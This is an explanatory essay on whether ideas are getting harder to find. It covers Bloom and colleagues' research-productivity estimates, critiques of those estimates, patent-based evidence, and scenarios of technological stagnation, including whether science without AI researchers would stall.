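# Declining research productivity and whether science without AI researchers would stagnate

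## Ideas, researchers and what stagnation would mean

Economists and philosophers have recently discussed the possibility of technological stagnation, in which science stops advancing because too few people are left to do research that keeps getting harder. The worry comes from trends in research productivity and births. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that research effort has risen substantially across many industries while progress per researcher has fallen sharply. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who co-wrote that paper, points out that women in high-income countries already have fewer than two children on average, and asks what happens to growth if the world's population shrinks instead of levelling off.

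Either trend alone might be manageable. Cold Takes' *Why it matters if ideas get harder to find*, a blog post, treats further stagnation in science as the default and lists population growth among the most likely ways to avoid it, but that won't help if the population is about to fall. The philosopher William MacAskill put the two trends together in the book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a critical reading, takes MacAskill to be saying that stagnation is inevitable because innovation gets harder and harder and fertility drops as countries get richer. Whether it is inevitable depends on how ideas, people and growth are related, and on what "stagnation" means, since people use the word for at least three quite different futures.

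### How an idea raises everyone's income

An essay in the magazine Asterisk uses the example of a factory that makes 100 cars a day. If the owner builds an exact copy, with the same machines and equally skilled workers, the two factories make 200. Output has doubled, but so has the workforce, so the average worker is no richer. Adding machines without adding workers helps for a while, but each extra machine adds less than the one before. A country that relied on investment alone would therefore have to reinvest a larger share of its output every year to keep growing at the same rate, and eventually it would have to invest more than it produced.

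The owner did not have to duplicate the design of the car or the idea of an assembly line. The economist Paul Romer built a theory of growth on this observation and shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in economics for it. Most goods are rival: if one person is using a surgeon's time or a gallon of petrol, nobody else can. Ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same one at once. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, a review of the prize-winning work, repeats one of Romer's favourite examples, oral rehydration therapy. This is a recipe for dissolving some cheap minerals, salts and a little sugar in water, and it saves children who would otherwise die of diarrhoea. Once somebody had found the right proportions, the recipe could save any number of children every year.

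The mathematics is short. Write A for the level of technology, X for all the rival inputs together (workers, machines, materials) and F for the rule that turns them into output Y. Copying the factory doubles X and leaves A alone:

F(A, 2X) = 2Y

If technology improves twofold as well, output must more than double, provided that better technology is of any use at all:

F(2A, 2X) > 2Y

Economists call this increasing returns to scale, and it lets income per person keep rising. One more computer makes one worker more productive, but the first spreadsheet program made any number of workers more productive. Average income therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on the number of ideas per person. Extra car workers only make more cars, whereas extra researchers can raise everyone's income.

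Somebody has to pay for research. If a firm pays every worker and machine what each adds to output, it has nothing left to pay the inventor. Romer argued that inventors therefore need some market power, such as a patent provides, and that even then later inventors get much of the benefit free. So the number of researchers depends on institutions as well as on the size of the population.

### Measuring progress per researcher

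Ideas cannot be counted directly across a whole economy, so economists usually use total factor productivity (TFP) as a proxy. TFP is the part of output that labour and capital do not account for. If output grows by 3% in a year, and extra workers and equipment explain two percentage points of that, TFP has grown by about 1%. Economists commonly treat TFP as the A in the equations above, but it is an imperfect measure of ideas. An excellent new seed, for example, will not raise TFP until farmers use it.

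With technology measured in this way, its growth splits into two factors:

growth rate of technology = research productivity × number of effective researchers

The number of "effective researchers" is research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers. A laboratory that spends $10 million a year, where a skilled worker earns $100,000, counts as 100 effective researchers even if half the money goes on microscopes. Economists then calculate research productivity by dividing the growth rate by the number of effective researchers. This makes the equation linking the three an identity, meaning that it is true by definition. It is useful for tracking productivity but cannot explain why productivity rose or fell.

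Declines in research productivity and in the number of researchers compound. If a million effective researchers produce growth of 1% a year and research productivity then halves, the world needs two million to sustain that growth. With only half a million, growth drops to 0.25% a year.

Economists measure research productivity here in percentage improvements, so it can fall even when researchers discover as much as before. Someone who adds one unit a year to a stock of 100 units raises it by 1%, but when the stock has reached 200, the same yearly unit raises it by only 0.5%. Their measured productivity has halved, although their yearly output is unchanged. Falling research productivity therefore means that a fixed number of scientists cannot sustain a fixed percentage rate of growth. It does not necessarily mean that they have got worse at their work or that they find fewer things.

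### Slower, stopped or going backwards

Imagine a world whose technology stands at 100 and whose people add one unit this year. Three things might happen next.

If the population stays constant, people go on adding one unit every year. Percentage growth falls towards zero, but technology eventually passes any given level, so this is a *slowdown without a ceiling*.

If the population instead shrinks by 1% a year, the yearly additions shrink with it: 1, then 0.99, then about 0.98, and so on. The additions never stop, but their sum never exceeds 100, so technology rises from 100 towards a *ceiling* of 200 and never passes it.

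If people also forget how to do things, the result could be a *loss of technology*. Suppose the same shrinking population loses half a percent of its technology each year because nobody is left who knows how to use it. (This rate is invented for illustration.) Technology still rises at first, to a little over 112 after nearly sixty years. Then losses overtake discoveries, and after about 140 years technology is back where it started and still falling.

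| Technology level (100 today) | After 100 years | After 500 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown without a ceiling: constant population | 200 | 600 | 1,100 |
| Ceiling: population shrinks 1% a year | 163 | 199 | 200 |
| Loss: population shrinks 1% a year and people forget 0.5% of technology a year | 108 | 23 | 2 |

The constant and shrinking worlds look similar for a long time. If nobody forgets anything, the constant world reaches 150 after fifty years and the shrinking world reaches about 139. An economist with imperfect data could easily fail to tell which one they were living in, even though the constant world will grow without limit while the shrinking world approaches 200.

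The imaginary numbers are more optimistic than the measured ones in at least one respect, because they assume that each person can go on adding the same amount for ever. Jones, drawing on the estimates in Bloom and colleagues, uses figures which imply that each doubling of technology cuts the growth rate that a given research force can achieve to about an eighth. Technology still has no ceiling, but if growth starts at 1% a year and the population stays constant, the first doubling takes about 230 years, the second nearly 1,900 more, and the third about 15,000. Jones also notes that in Romer's 1990 model, research stops altogether if the population is too small, because the market for inventions is then too small to reward anybody for making them. That problem does not arise in models where people have ideas in the course of ordinary work.

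Jones calculates where income per person would settle if it is growing at 1% a year today and the population falls by 1% a year. Income settles at about 2.7 times its present level if ideas do not get harder to find, but only 60–90% above its present level if they get harder at the estimated rate. A falling population is therefore enough to cap income, and harder ideas lower the cap. Jones calls this outcome, in which living standards level off while the population gradually disappears, the "Empty Planet". The calculation assumes that everyone contributes ideas, so the research force shrinks as fast as the population. A society that moved more of its people into research could delay the levelling-off for a while.

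Neither technology nor income declines in that model. As Jones explained to Gilson (2022), in *Baby Bust*, people keep getting richer up to a point and then stay there. This result depends on the form of the equations, which have a term for discovery but none for forgetting. In practice, societies have sometimes lost ideas. For example, people lost the Romans' concrete and had to reinvent it. The economist Michael Kremer noted in 1993 that the technology of Tasmania's small population declined over thousands of years, and that the still smaller population of Flinders Island died out entirely several thousand years after settling there. Kremer thought such cases were probably of little importance for the world as a whole. That seems reasonable for a world of billions in which populations are growing, but less obviously so if the world's population is shrinking.

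### Why falling short might matter

How bad any of this would be depends partly on how much is left to discover. A civilisation's *technological potential* is the set of physically possible capabilities it could reach with unlimited time and effort. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed the "Technological Completion Conjecture", which holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. On this view, which projects get funded first hardly matters in the very long run, because neglected capabilities become easy to develop once instruments and general understanding have improved enough.

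Bostrom did not offer the conjecture as a certainty. Some technology might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of effort would produce it, or people might never develop something they could have. The conjecture's "unless" clause matters more here. In a slowdown without a ceiling, research continues and the conjecture still applies. If full potential lay at ten times today's technology (a made-up figure), a constant population would get there in about 33,000 years on the estimates Jones uses. A population dwindling towards nothing would never get there, because its research would effectively cease.

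In a later paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom called this second kind of future "permanent stagnation" and counted it as an existential catastrophe, in the same broad category as human extinction. In this future, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, by which Bostrom means productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. This could happen without anyone dying early, because the loss consists of what never comes about. A billion people living on Earth for a billion years would amount to about 10^16 lives of normal length, or some 10^18 years of life. Bostrom's lower bound for a civilisation that spread through the reachable universe is 10^34 years of biological human life. By that count, a humanity that stayed on one planet, even in comfort and peace, would miss nearly all the life it could have had.

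You may well reject that count, because it treats people who never come into existence as a loss, and many thoughtful people do not think that failing to create someone deprives anyone of anything. Part of the case does not depend on that assumption. Bostrom observes in his 2009 essay that people whose yearly risk of dying stayed where it is at age 20 could expect to live for roughly a thousand years. If a technology that could do that is possible and research levels off before finding it, people who did exist lose those years. He also warns against calling every growth in capability "progress", since new capabilities can make things worse. So falling short of technological potential is a loss only if people would on balance have used the missing capabilities well.

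### Science without AI researchers

All these calculations leave out artificial intelligence, which by late 2026 is part of how research works. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's finding that AI agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, although the company says that humans remain central to the work. Its stated aim is an automated AI researcher (OpenAI, *Research acceleration*, 2026).

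*Human-only science* means research in which people make the discoveries. They may use computers as tools, for example to run a simulation or search a database, but no AI works as a researcher. It is already out of date as a forecast, but it is useful as a counterfactual for asking how much depends on AI, and as a description of something that governments or scientists might choose.

Limits on AI are already under discussion. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and wants mandatory safety rules. Sloman (2026), in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, describes rules that a group of researchers proposed earlier in the year to stop AI from overpowering humans in mathematics. Slowing AI down or governing its use is far less drastic than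 removing it from research. A ban would also have to be worldwide and permanent to hold back technology indefinitely, and Bostrom thought such a ban on technological development in general would be very hard to arrange.

Removing AI from research is different from freezing its capabilities at their present level. If AI were removed, human researchers would carry on alone, without the work that agents already do. A freeze would leave those agents at work, and would not by itself limit how many copies of them people could run. In the imaginary shrinking world, suppose that frozen AI permanently doubles what each person discovers in a year. The yearly additions then start at two units instead of one, and the ceiling rises from 200 to 300. The ceiling disappears only if the AI systems can do enough of the research themselves that their growing numbers make up for the missing people.

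## How research productivity is measured and how far it has fallen

Dividing growth by the number of researchers produces a figure, but the figure means little without something to compare it with. Bloom and colleagues took their benchmark from the growth models that most economists were using at the time. In those models a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at a fixed percentage rate for ever:

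growth rate of technology = α × number of researchers

Here α is research productivity, and the models treat it as a constant. If they are right, permanently doubling the number of researchers will permanently double the growth rate. Measuring α over several decades tests whether it is constant.

### How the measurement works

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research productivity by taking the annual growth rate of an output that research is supposed to improve, such as the number of transistors on a computer chip, and dividing it by the number of effective researchers. It calculates the number of researchers by dividing what firms and governments spent on improving the output by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree.

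Dividing research spending by wages matters because it keeps rising pay from looking like falling productivity. If technology doubles everybody's wages over forty years, a laboratory must double its budget to keep the same hundred people. Dividing growth by dollars would then suggest that research productivity had halved, although the same hundred people were producing the same growth. Dividing by wages also roughly adjusts for talent, because if laboratories hire the best people first and pay later recruits less, the later recruits count for less.

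The US economy makes a good worked case. For output the authors use TFP growth. For spending they use investment in "intellectual property products" from the national accounts, which is mostly research and development but also includes software, books, music and films. TFP grew by 1.82% a year in the 1930s and by 1.01% a year between 2000 and 2014, while the effective number of researchers rose 23-fold. Setting the 1930s research force at 1:

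- 1930s: 1.82 ÷ 1 = 1.82
- 2000s: 1.01 ÷ 23 = 0.044

Research productivity, measured as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, fell about 41-fold. Most of that fall comes from the increase in researchers, and slower growth accounts for a factor of only 1.8.

On average, research productivity halved about every 13 years, so the country would have had to double its research effort that often to keep growth steady. It doubled its effort only about every 16 years, and growth slowed. The decline was uneven. Research productivity fell eightfold between the 1960s and the 2000s but only 1.7-fold between the 1980s and the 2000s, and it rose slightly in the 1990s.

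This calculation assumes that two researchers working at the same time achieve twice as much as one. If they duplicate each other's work, that duplication accounts for some of the apparent decline. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" considers halving the growth rate of research effort to allow for this, which it calls an extreme adjustment. With that adjustment, effort would have risen about fivefold instead of 23-fold, and research productivity would still have fallen about ninefold.

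### Why the national figure needed case studies

National research productivity can fall even if nobody's research has become less productive. Suppose an economy has ten products, each with 100 researchers who improve it by 2% a year. Later it has a hundred products, each with 100 researchers who still improve it by 2% a year. The number of researchers has risen tenfold and growth is still 2%, so national research productivity has fallen tenfold, although research productivity for each product is unchanged. In the late 1990s several economists, including Howitt and Peretto, built models along these lines to defend the assumption that α is constant. Bloom and colleagues therefore had to look at individual products.

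Studying individual products can also overstate the decline in research productivity. Steam engines long ago stopped improving much, but by then engineers had moved on to electricity, and they later moved on to semiconductors. Bloom said in an interview that individual fields obviously slow down, and that what matters is whether enough new ones come along. Case studies can't settle whether enough do, but the national figure can help, because national research productivity should not have fallen 41-fold if new fields had been making up for old ones.

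The two kinds of evidence make up for each other's weaknesses fairly well, but Bloom and colleagues acknowledge one gap, which is that inventing new products may be as easy as ever if all the extra researchers have gone into improving existing ones. They think this is unlikely because they know of no model in which this would happen as the population grows.

### What the case studies found

The table gives the main results. Its last column shows what happens when the authors count research more broadly or more narrowly.

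| Output | Period | Research effort | Research productivity | With a different count of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy (TFP) | 1930s–2000s | up 23-fold | down 41-fold | – |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | up 18-fold | down 18-fold | down 8- to 26-fold |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down 52-fold | down 12-fold |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down 19-fold | down 5.8-fold |
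| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | up 11-fold | down 3.8-fold | up 1.7-fold |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | up 6-fold | down 12-fold | down 3.8-fold |
| Years of life saved, all cancers | 1975–2006 | up 14-fold | down 4.8-fold | down 1.2-fold |
| Years of life saved, breast cancer | 1975–2006 | up 16-fold | down 23-fold | down 8.2-fold |
| Years of life saved, heart disease | 1968–2011 | up 24-fold | down 25-fold | down 5.3-fold |
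| Sales of listed firms, over three decades | 1980–2015 | up 3.8-fold | down 9.2-fold | – |

The chip study concerns Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows by roughly 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues treat that rate as constant, so the whole decline in research productivity comes from rising research effort, which they measure by adding up research spending by 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers. The size of the decline depends on how much of that spending they count. By 2010 only 8% of Intel's patents were for semiconductors, against 75% in its early days, and counting only the relevant share of each firm's research reduces the decline from 18-fold to eightfold. (An early draft of the paper put the rise in researchers at 75-fold.) For the published article, they also replaced the transistor count with total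 factor productivity growth in the semiconductor industry, and research productivity still fell by a factor of between 5 and 13.

For crops, the main count of research includes only work on better seeds, while the broader count adds work on pests and weeds. Yields of the four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5% a year. Cotton is the exception in the table, because its research productivity rose on the broader count. The paper's statement that research productivity is falling "everywhere we look" is therefore a slight exaggeration.

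Research productivity is harder to measure in medicine because nobody records how much laboratories spend on each disease. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" counts scientific publications instead. The steeper declines in the table are based on clinical trials, and the gentler ones on all publications. For each published cancer trial, more than eight years of life were saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. Research productivity for cancer had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, however, so research in a young field may get easier before it gets harder. In the paper's 2017 draft, new drug approvals per effective researcher fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, then partly recovered, but were still down fivefold in 2014.

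The firm data cover far more of the economy but measure ideas less well. The authors measure output by sales growth and leave out any decade in which a firm's sales shrank. Sales growth is a doubtful measure of ideas because young firms often grow fast and then slow down, whether or not ideas are getting scarcer. Among the 469 firms they could follow across three decades, about 12% had rising research productivity. The published article adds a check with census data on American manufacturers, in which the authors could count scientists directly instead of inferring their number from budgets. In the census data, research productivity fell by about 6% a year.

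### Percentages or fixed amounts

All of the results except the medical ones depend on measuring progress in percentages. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this and concede that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" The economist Brad DeLong agreed in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* that ideas are getting harder to find under their specification, but asked why that specification should be the benchmark.

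Measured research productivity can depend heavily on how an idea is defined. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) recalculated the chip study using the same data but assuming that each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. Chips were gaining transistors over a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971, with 18 times the researchers, so research productivity by this definition *rose* about 64,000-fold.

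The 64,000 figure is a poor measure of ingenuity, because adding a thousand transistors was a big achievement when a chip held 3,500 of them and is trivial on a chip that holds billions. Percentages seem a more sensible unit for chips, though the case for using fixed amounts is much stronger for the economy as a whole.

Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that new ideas add to the stock of knowledge and do not multiply it. By his account, American TFP has risen in a straight line for about ninety years, and a straight line beats an exponential curve in every country with TFP data. The yearly additions grew around 1650, 1830 and 1930, and stayed much the same size in between. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, reach the same conclusion for the United States with a statistical method that starts by treating the additive model as unlikely and still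 ends up preferring it. Professional forecasts and international data also fit the additive model better. (This is Callum Jones, not the Charles Jones who co-wrote the research-productivity paper.)

Some of the 41-fold decline could be an artefact of measuring growth in percentages, since a fixed addition to TFP is a smaller percentage when TFP is higher. TFP grew by about 1.5% a year on average, so if it was 100 in the 1930s, it was roughly 290 in the 2000s.

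| | 1930s | 2000s | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP level | 100 | about 290 | up 2.9-fold |
| Points added per year | 1.8 | about 2.9 | up 1.6-fold |
| Effective researchers | 1 | 23 | up 23-fold |
| Points added per researcher | 1.8 | about 0.13 | down 14-fold |

Measuring growth by the amount added each year, rather than by percentage, reduces the decline in research productivity from 41-fold to about 14-fold. If the yearly additions had stayed the same size, as a strictly linear model requires, the decline would be 23-fold. The additive model would imply constant research productivity only if the number of researchers had also stayed constant, but it grew. The same applies to corn. Guzey and colleagues point out that crop yields grew linearly and that the original paper used percentages anyway. But if farmers gained about the same number of bushels per acre each year while seed research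 rose 23-fold, then bushels gained per researcher fell about 23-fold.

The imaginary constant population in the previous section kept adding one unit of technology a year forever. But the United States needed about 23 times as many researchers to add between 1 and 1.6 times as much technology a year. With a constant number of researchers, it would presumably have added less and less.

Whether growth is additive is still disputed. A commenter in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear*, a forum thread, summarises a critique which found that exponential curves fit long-run trends better in a fair comparison. On that view, the straight line fits recent data better mainly because of what Philippon assumed about how actual TFP scatters around its trend. The jumps in 1650, 1830 and 1930 are also a problem for the additive model, because a series of straight lines, each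 steeper than the last, looks rather like an exponential curve over a long period. Anyone using the model to forecast the next few centuries has to guess whether there will be another jump, because the model doesn't predict them.

Guzey and colleagues also argue that "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" changes its units to suit the data. For medicine, the paper counts years of life expectancy instead of percentages, because life expectancy rises by a fairly steady number of years per decade. Always choosing the unit in which progress looks steady, the critics argue, keeps measured output flat, so any increase in researchers automatically appears as a fall in productivity. Using a logarithmic unit, in which each extra year of life takes more ideas than the last, they calculate that medical research productivity rose 1.2-fold between 1975 and 2006.

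Bloom and colleagues replied in September 2021 that ideas have no natural unit, so they study exponential growth, the kind that has raised living standards for more than a century. If even straight-line progress takes exponentially more research, they said, then exponential progress is certainly getting harder. This is a good defense of the narrower claim that exponential growth is getting harder to achieve, but the critics are right that the authors did not always keep to that claim. In a business magazine, they told managers that "unique, original, and untapped ideas" were getting more expensive to find, which they had not measured. Matt Clancy, who reviewed the debate over their work for the OECD, finds considerable agreement about what the data show, provided that progress is measured as exponential growth.

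### What the outputs and budgets leave out

Even if the authors use the right unit, TFP may be a poor measure of technological progress. American TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982. Over the same years, Guzey and colleagues note, the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16%, and Americans gained 2.6 years of life expectancy. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its income per person had doubled. TFP can fall without any loss of technology because it also reflects recessions, regulation and how well an economy uses its workers and capital. It also misses most of the value of free goods. When readers switched from printed encyclopaedias to Wikipedia, they presumably benefited, but measured output fell.

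These objections seriously weaken TFP as a measure of innovation in any particular decade or country, but they weaken the evidence for a 41-fold decline over seventy years much less. Bloom and colleagues point out that an error of constant size hardly matters. For example, if true growth was one percentage point higher than measured in both periods, research productivity fell 32-fold instead of 41-fold. For there to have been no decline, unmeasured growth would have had to keep pace with the number of researchers, and TFP would have had to grow by about 42% a year in the 2000s.

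The critics' example suggests how large the unmeasured gains could plausibly be. They ask readers on a salary of $200,000 whether they would give up half of it to keep the internet, and suggest that many would. Suppose, very generously, that the internet has doubled everyone's income over thirty years and that none of this gain appears in the statistics. Recent growth would then be about 2.3 percentage points a year higher than measured. Even with that adjustment, and assuming no unmeasured gains in the 1930s, research productivity would still have fallen more than twelvefold.

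The count of researchers also has problems, and the worst may be accounting for differences in talent. Adjusting for wages solves this only if firms pay people in proportion to what they discover, which they don't. Steve Wozniak, who designed the first Apple computers, earned $25,000 a year at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, about 1.2 times the average for male graduates. Guzey and colleagues imagine ten geniuses who produce every idea behind Moore's law until Google hires them away. The chip industry replaces them with a thousand ordinary engineers, each paid a fifth as much. Spending on salaries rises 20-fold, and the wage-adjusted count would show a 20-fold increase in the researchers needed, although the cause was the loss of the best people.

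The critics go on to show how one might make the chip result disappear. They start from the 18-fold increase in researchers and apply four corrections:

1. Leave out research that has nothing to do with semiconductors, as the authors do in one of their own checks. The increase falls to eightfold.
2. Assume that half of the remaining semiconductor research now goes into sensors, solar cells and other uses. It falls to fourfold.
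3. Assume that the average researcher has become a quarter as productive because top talent moved into software. The increase is gone.
4. Assume that older, more bureaucratic firms make it twice as hard to turn an idea into a product. Ideas have now become twice as *easy* to find.

Guzey and colleagues present this as a hypothetical exercise and say they find it implausible that the number of researchers needed for each doubling stayed constant. The original authors made the same point in their reply. The exercise still shows that the figure of 18 is uncertain. The fourth correction differs from the others because it changes only the explanation for the decline. If bureaucracy makes researchers half as effective, research productivity really has halved. The cause matters for policy because a government can reform institutions but can't make easy discoveries available again once they have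 been made.

The medical results seem less reliable. For cancer, the authors measured deaths among people who already had a diagnosis, which leaves out any gains from prevention. For heart disease, they included those gains by measuring deaths in the whole population. One of them explained the difference in a code comment, saying that the overall death rate from breast cancer had risen between 1975 and the early 1990s, probably because people were surviving other diseases long enough to get it. That is a reasonable explanation, but the authors chose the measure after seeing the data, so I would not put much weight on the exact figure for any one disease.

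Guzey and colleagues conclude that nobody knows whether ideas are getting harder to find. But they agree with "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" on the narrower question that started the research, which is whether doubling research would double the growth rate. They doubt that anyone really believes it would, and they quote Paul Romer, whose 1990 model implies it, conceding in 2018 that there must be "some kind of diminishing returns".

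### Research that pays off later and wears out

The method also divides this year's growth by this year's number of researchers, which assumes that research raises productivity in the year it is funded. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that this is wildly unrealistic. They are agricultural economists, and in their field a new crop variety can take many years to breed and many more to spread. In the two standard models of agricultural research, a year's spending affects productivity for 35 or 50 years, with the effect rising from zero to a peak and then fading.

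A delay alone would not change the result much. If research effort grows at a steady rate, it rises by the same factor between the 1910s and the 1980s as between the 1930s and the 2000s, so dividing each decade's growth by the number of researchers twenty years earlier gives the same decline. The fading matters much more. Pests evolve, the climate changes, and crop varieties lose their resistance to disease, so some research only makes up for these losses.

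In the models that Alston and Pardey favour, productivity depends on the stock of knowledge in use, K, which is a weighted sum of past research:

TFP = c × K^ε

The constant c sets the scale, and ε is the percentage by which TFP rises when the stock of knowledge grows by 1%. If the weights on past research stay the same, research is by their definition as productive as before. Suppose research grows by 4.3% a year, as effort did in the United States. The stock of knowledge eventually grows at the same rate, and if ε is 0.35 (a value chosen here to fit), TFP grows by about 1.5% a year. After seventy-odd years, research has risen 23-fold and TFP is still growing at 1.5%. Research productivity as Bloom and colleagues measure it would have fallen 23-fold, although every dollar of research still adds as much to the stock of knowledge as it did at the start.

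Alston and Pardey doubt the spending series behind those estimates, but when they built their own, growth per unit of research still fell 38-fold between 1935 and 2005. They accept this decline but deny that it means researchers have become less productive. The disagreement is largely about what to call the same fact. In both accounts, percentage growth continues only if research keeps growing.

Their alternative implies a worse outcome for a world that runs short of researchers. Suppose that 15% of the knowledge in use wears out every year, a rate that many studies of industrial research assume. With a stock of 100 units, researchers must add 15 units a year to keep the stock constant. A constant research force eventually adds only enough to replace what is lost, so productivity stops growing. If the research force then halves, the stock falls towards 50. In the previous section's terms,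 constant effort under this alternative leads to a ceiling, and shrinking effort leads to a loss of technology.

Such a high depreciation rate probably can't describe the world's technology as a whole. Much of what economists call depreciation happens because something better comes along, which would stop happening if research stopped. Farmers would keep using the best tractors they had. Pesticides would still become less effective, though, because insects would keep evolving.

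## What patents, firm records and citations show

Bloom and colleagues inferred research productivity from growth, so anything else that slows growth would look like a shortage of ideas in their data. As an essay in Asterisk points out, if farmers didn't buy the better seeds that researchers bred, measured research productivity would fall even though the researchers were doing as well as ever.

Telling these possibilities apart requires a measure of ideas that isn't derived from growth. Some economists have used patents, which they can match to the firms that paid for the research. People who study science have used citations, on the theory that a breakthrough changes what later papers cite.

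### From research spending to patents

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) splits the path from research to growth into two steps: how many patents firms get for their research spending, and how much faster firms grow when they get more patents. If ideas are becoming scarcer, firms should be getting fewer patents for the same spending.

The study uses a panel, a data set that follows firms from year to year, covering almost every private employer in the United States outside farming from 1977 to 2021. The firm records come from the Census Bureau and were matched to patents by the names and locations of the patents' owners. This matching identified a firm for 92% of the patent records with an American owner. The patent analysis stops in 2016 because the patent office can take several years to decide on an application.

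In 2012–16, firms got about 1.5 times as many patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar as in 1977–81. Earlier studies had found a decline, but many covered only publicly traded firms, which did end the period with fewer patents per dollar. Those firms became less representative as their share of American patents fell from 63% to 55%. Earlier studies also concentrated on manufacturers, whose share of patents fell from over 70% in the 1970s to 30% in the 2010s.

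Fort and colleagues adjust research spending for consumer prices, whereas Bloom and colleagues divide it by the wages of skilled workers. This difference probably doesn't explain their disagreement. If skilled wages rose faster than prices, dividing by wages would produce a smaller estimated increase in researchers, so patents per researcher would have risen even more.

A simple patent count gives the telephone the same weight as a slightly better bottle cap. Fort and colleagues therefore also count breakthrough patents, which other economists had identified by comparing the texts of millions of patents. A patent scores highly if its wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones, and the top 5% count as breakthroughs. Asterisk lists the elevator, the typewriter and frozen food as examples.

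Breakthroughs per research dollar rose sharply around 1990, as personal computers and then the internet spread, and fell steeply afterwards. In 2007–11, the last years with data, they were still above their starting level. Asterisk reports a threefold increase since 1977, but Fort and colleagues say only that the ratio ended higher than it began. The trend depends heavily on the dates chosen, and a series starting in the early 1990s would show a large decline in breakthroughs per dollar.

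Averages can also change because different firms are doing the research. To deal with this, the authors compare each firm with itself at other times, using roughly this equation:

patents = constant × (research spending)^η

The exponent η is the percentage by which a firm's patents rise when its research spending rises by 1%, where spending includes past years, with 15% written off each year. Fort and colleagues estimate that η rose from 0.26 in 1977–81 to 0.48 in 2012–16. A firm that doubled its research spending would have got about 20% more patents in the early period and about 39% more in the later one. Each firm still faces steep diminishing returns, but less steep than before.

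Scarcity could also appear in the equation as a decline common to all firms, with each getting fewer patents than it used to for the same spending. Fort and colleagues looked for such a decline in 18 combinations of patent measure, spending measure and group of firms, and found a statistically significant one in only two. One of the two combined ordinary patents with research spending, which is the most direct test of the 18. Fort and colleagues concede that this result gives some support to the idea that patents are getting harder to obtain.

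### More patents per dollar, but not faster growth

Patents per dollar and research productivity as Bloom and colleagues define it can move in opposite directions, because patents are a count of new ideas, while Bloom and colleagues measured percentage growth.

In the table below, research spending triples and patents per unit of research rise 1.5-fold, about as they did in the United States. The other numbers are invented.

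| | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending | 10 | 30 | up 3-fold |
| New patents per unit of research | 5 | 7.5 | up 1.5-fold |
| New patents per year | 50 | 225 | up 4.5-fold |
| Stock of patents | 1,000 | 4,500 | up 4.5-fold |
| Growth of the stock | 5% | 5% | none |
| Growth per unit of research | 0.5% | 0.17% | down 3-fold |

Every researcher in this example produces more patents than before, but keeping the stock growing at 5% takes three times as much research. Research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues measure it, has therefore fallen threefold. In Romer's 1990 model, new ideas per researcher rise in proportion to the stock of ideas, so patents per unit of research should have risen 4.5-fold.

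Fort and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates predict more patents per year from extra research, but not necessarily faster growth in the stock of patents. They also report that the growth rate of the national patent stock rose over the period, with large swings. But because research spending roughly tripled, that growth rate would also have had to roughly triple to keep research productivity constant in percentage terms.

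The patent data count against a more pessimistic view. On the estimates Jones uses, each doubling of technology cuts the amount that a given research force adds per year to about a quarter of what it was. If every patent added the same amount to technology, patents per researcher should have fallen, but they seem to have risen. So either the typical patent now adds less than it used to, or something is stopping ideas from turning into growth.

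### The growth that patents do not explain

Fort and colleagues then try to tell these two explanations apart by comparing how fast each firm's stock of patents grew over five years with how fast its sales per worker grew. In 1977–82, if one firm's patent stock grew 10 percentage points faster than another's, its sales per worker grew about 1.2 points faster. In 2012–17, the difference was 3.7 points. These are correlations, and a firm that is doing well for other reasons may also patent more. Still, if patents had come to represent less innovation, you would expect the link to have weakened.

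The decline was in growth unrelated to a firm's own patents. The paper splits the sales growth of patenting firms into the part predicted by their patents, the part predicted by changes in their workforce, and everything else. The table adds up the paper's five-year figures for two decades. It leaves out 1987–92, when the Census Bureau began covering finance and growth appeared to jump.

| Sales growth of patenting firms, in percentage points | 1992–2002 | 2007–2017 |
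|---|---|---|
| Predicted by their patents | 5 | 4 |
| Predicted by changes in employment | 12 | 0 |
| Everything else | 10 | −4 |
| Total (parts may not add up because of rounding) | 26 | 0 |

Patents contributed almost as much in the later decade as in the earlier one, while the other two parts collapsed. The later decade includes the financial crisis, so some of this may have been temporary. The decline also looks less dramatic in the longer series than in the table. Growth in sales per worker not explained by patents, firm size or firm age rose until the early 1990s, then fell back to about its 1977–82 level by the end of the series.

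"Everything else" also includes the benefits a firm gets from other firms' inventions. Fort and colleagues suggest that these benefits may have shrunk, perhaps because firms have become better at keeping rivals from using their ideas. Recent ideas may also be less useful to anyone but their owners. That would be a serious kind of scarcity, because ideas raise everyone's income only if other people can use them.

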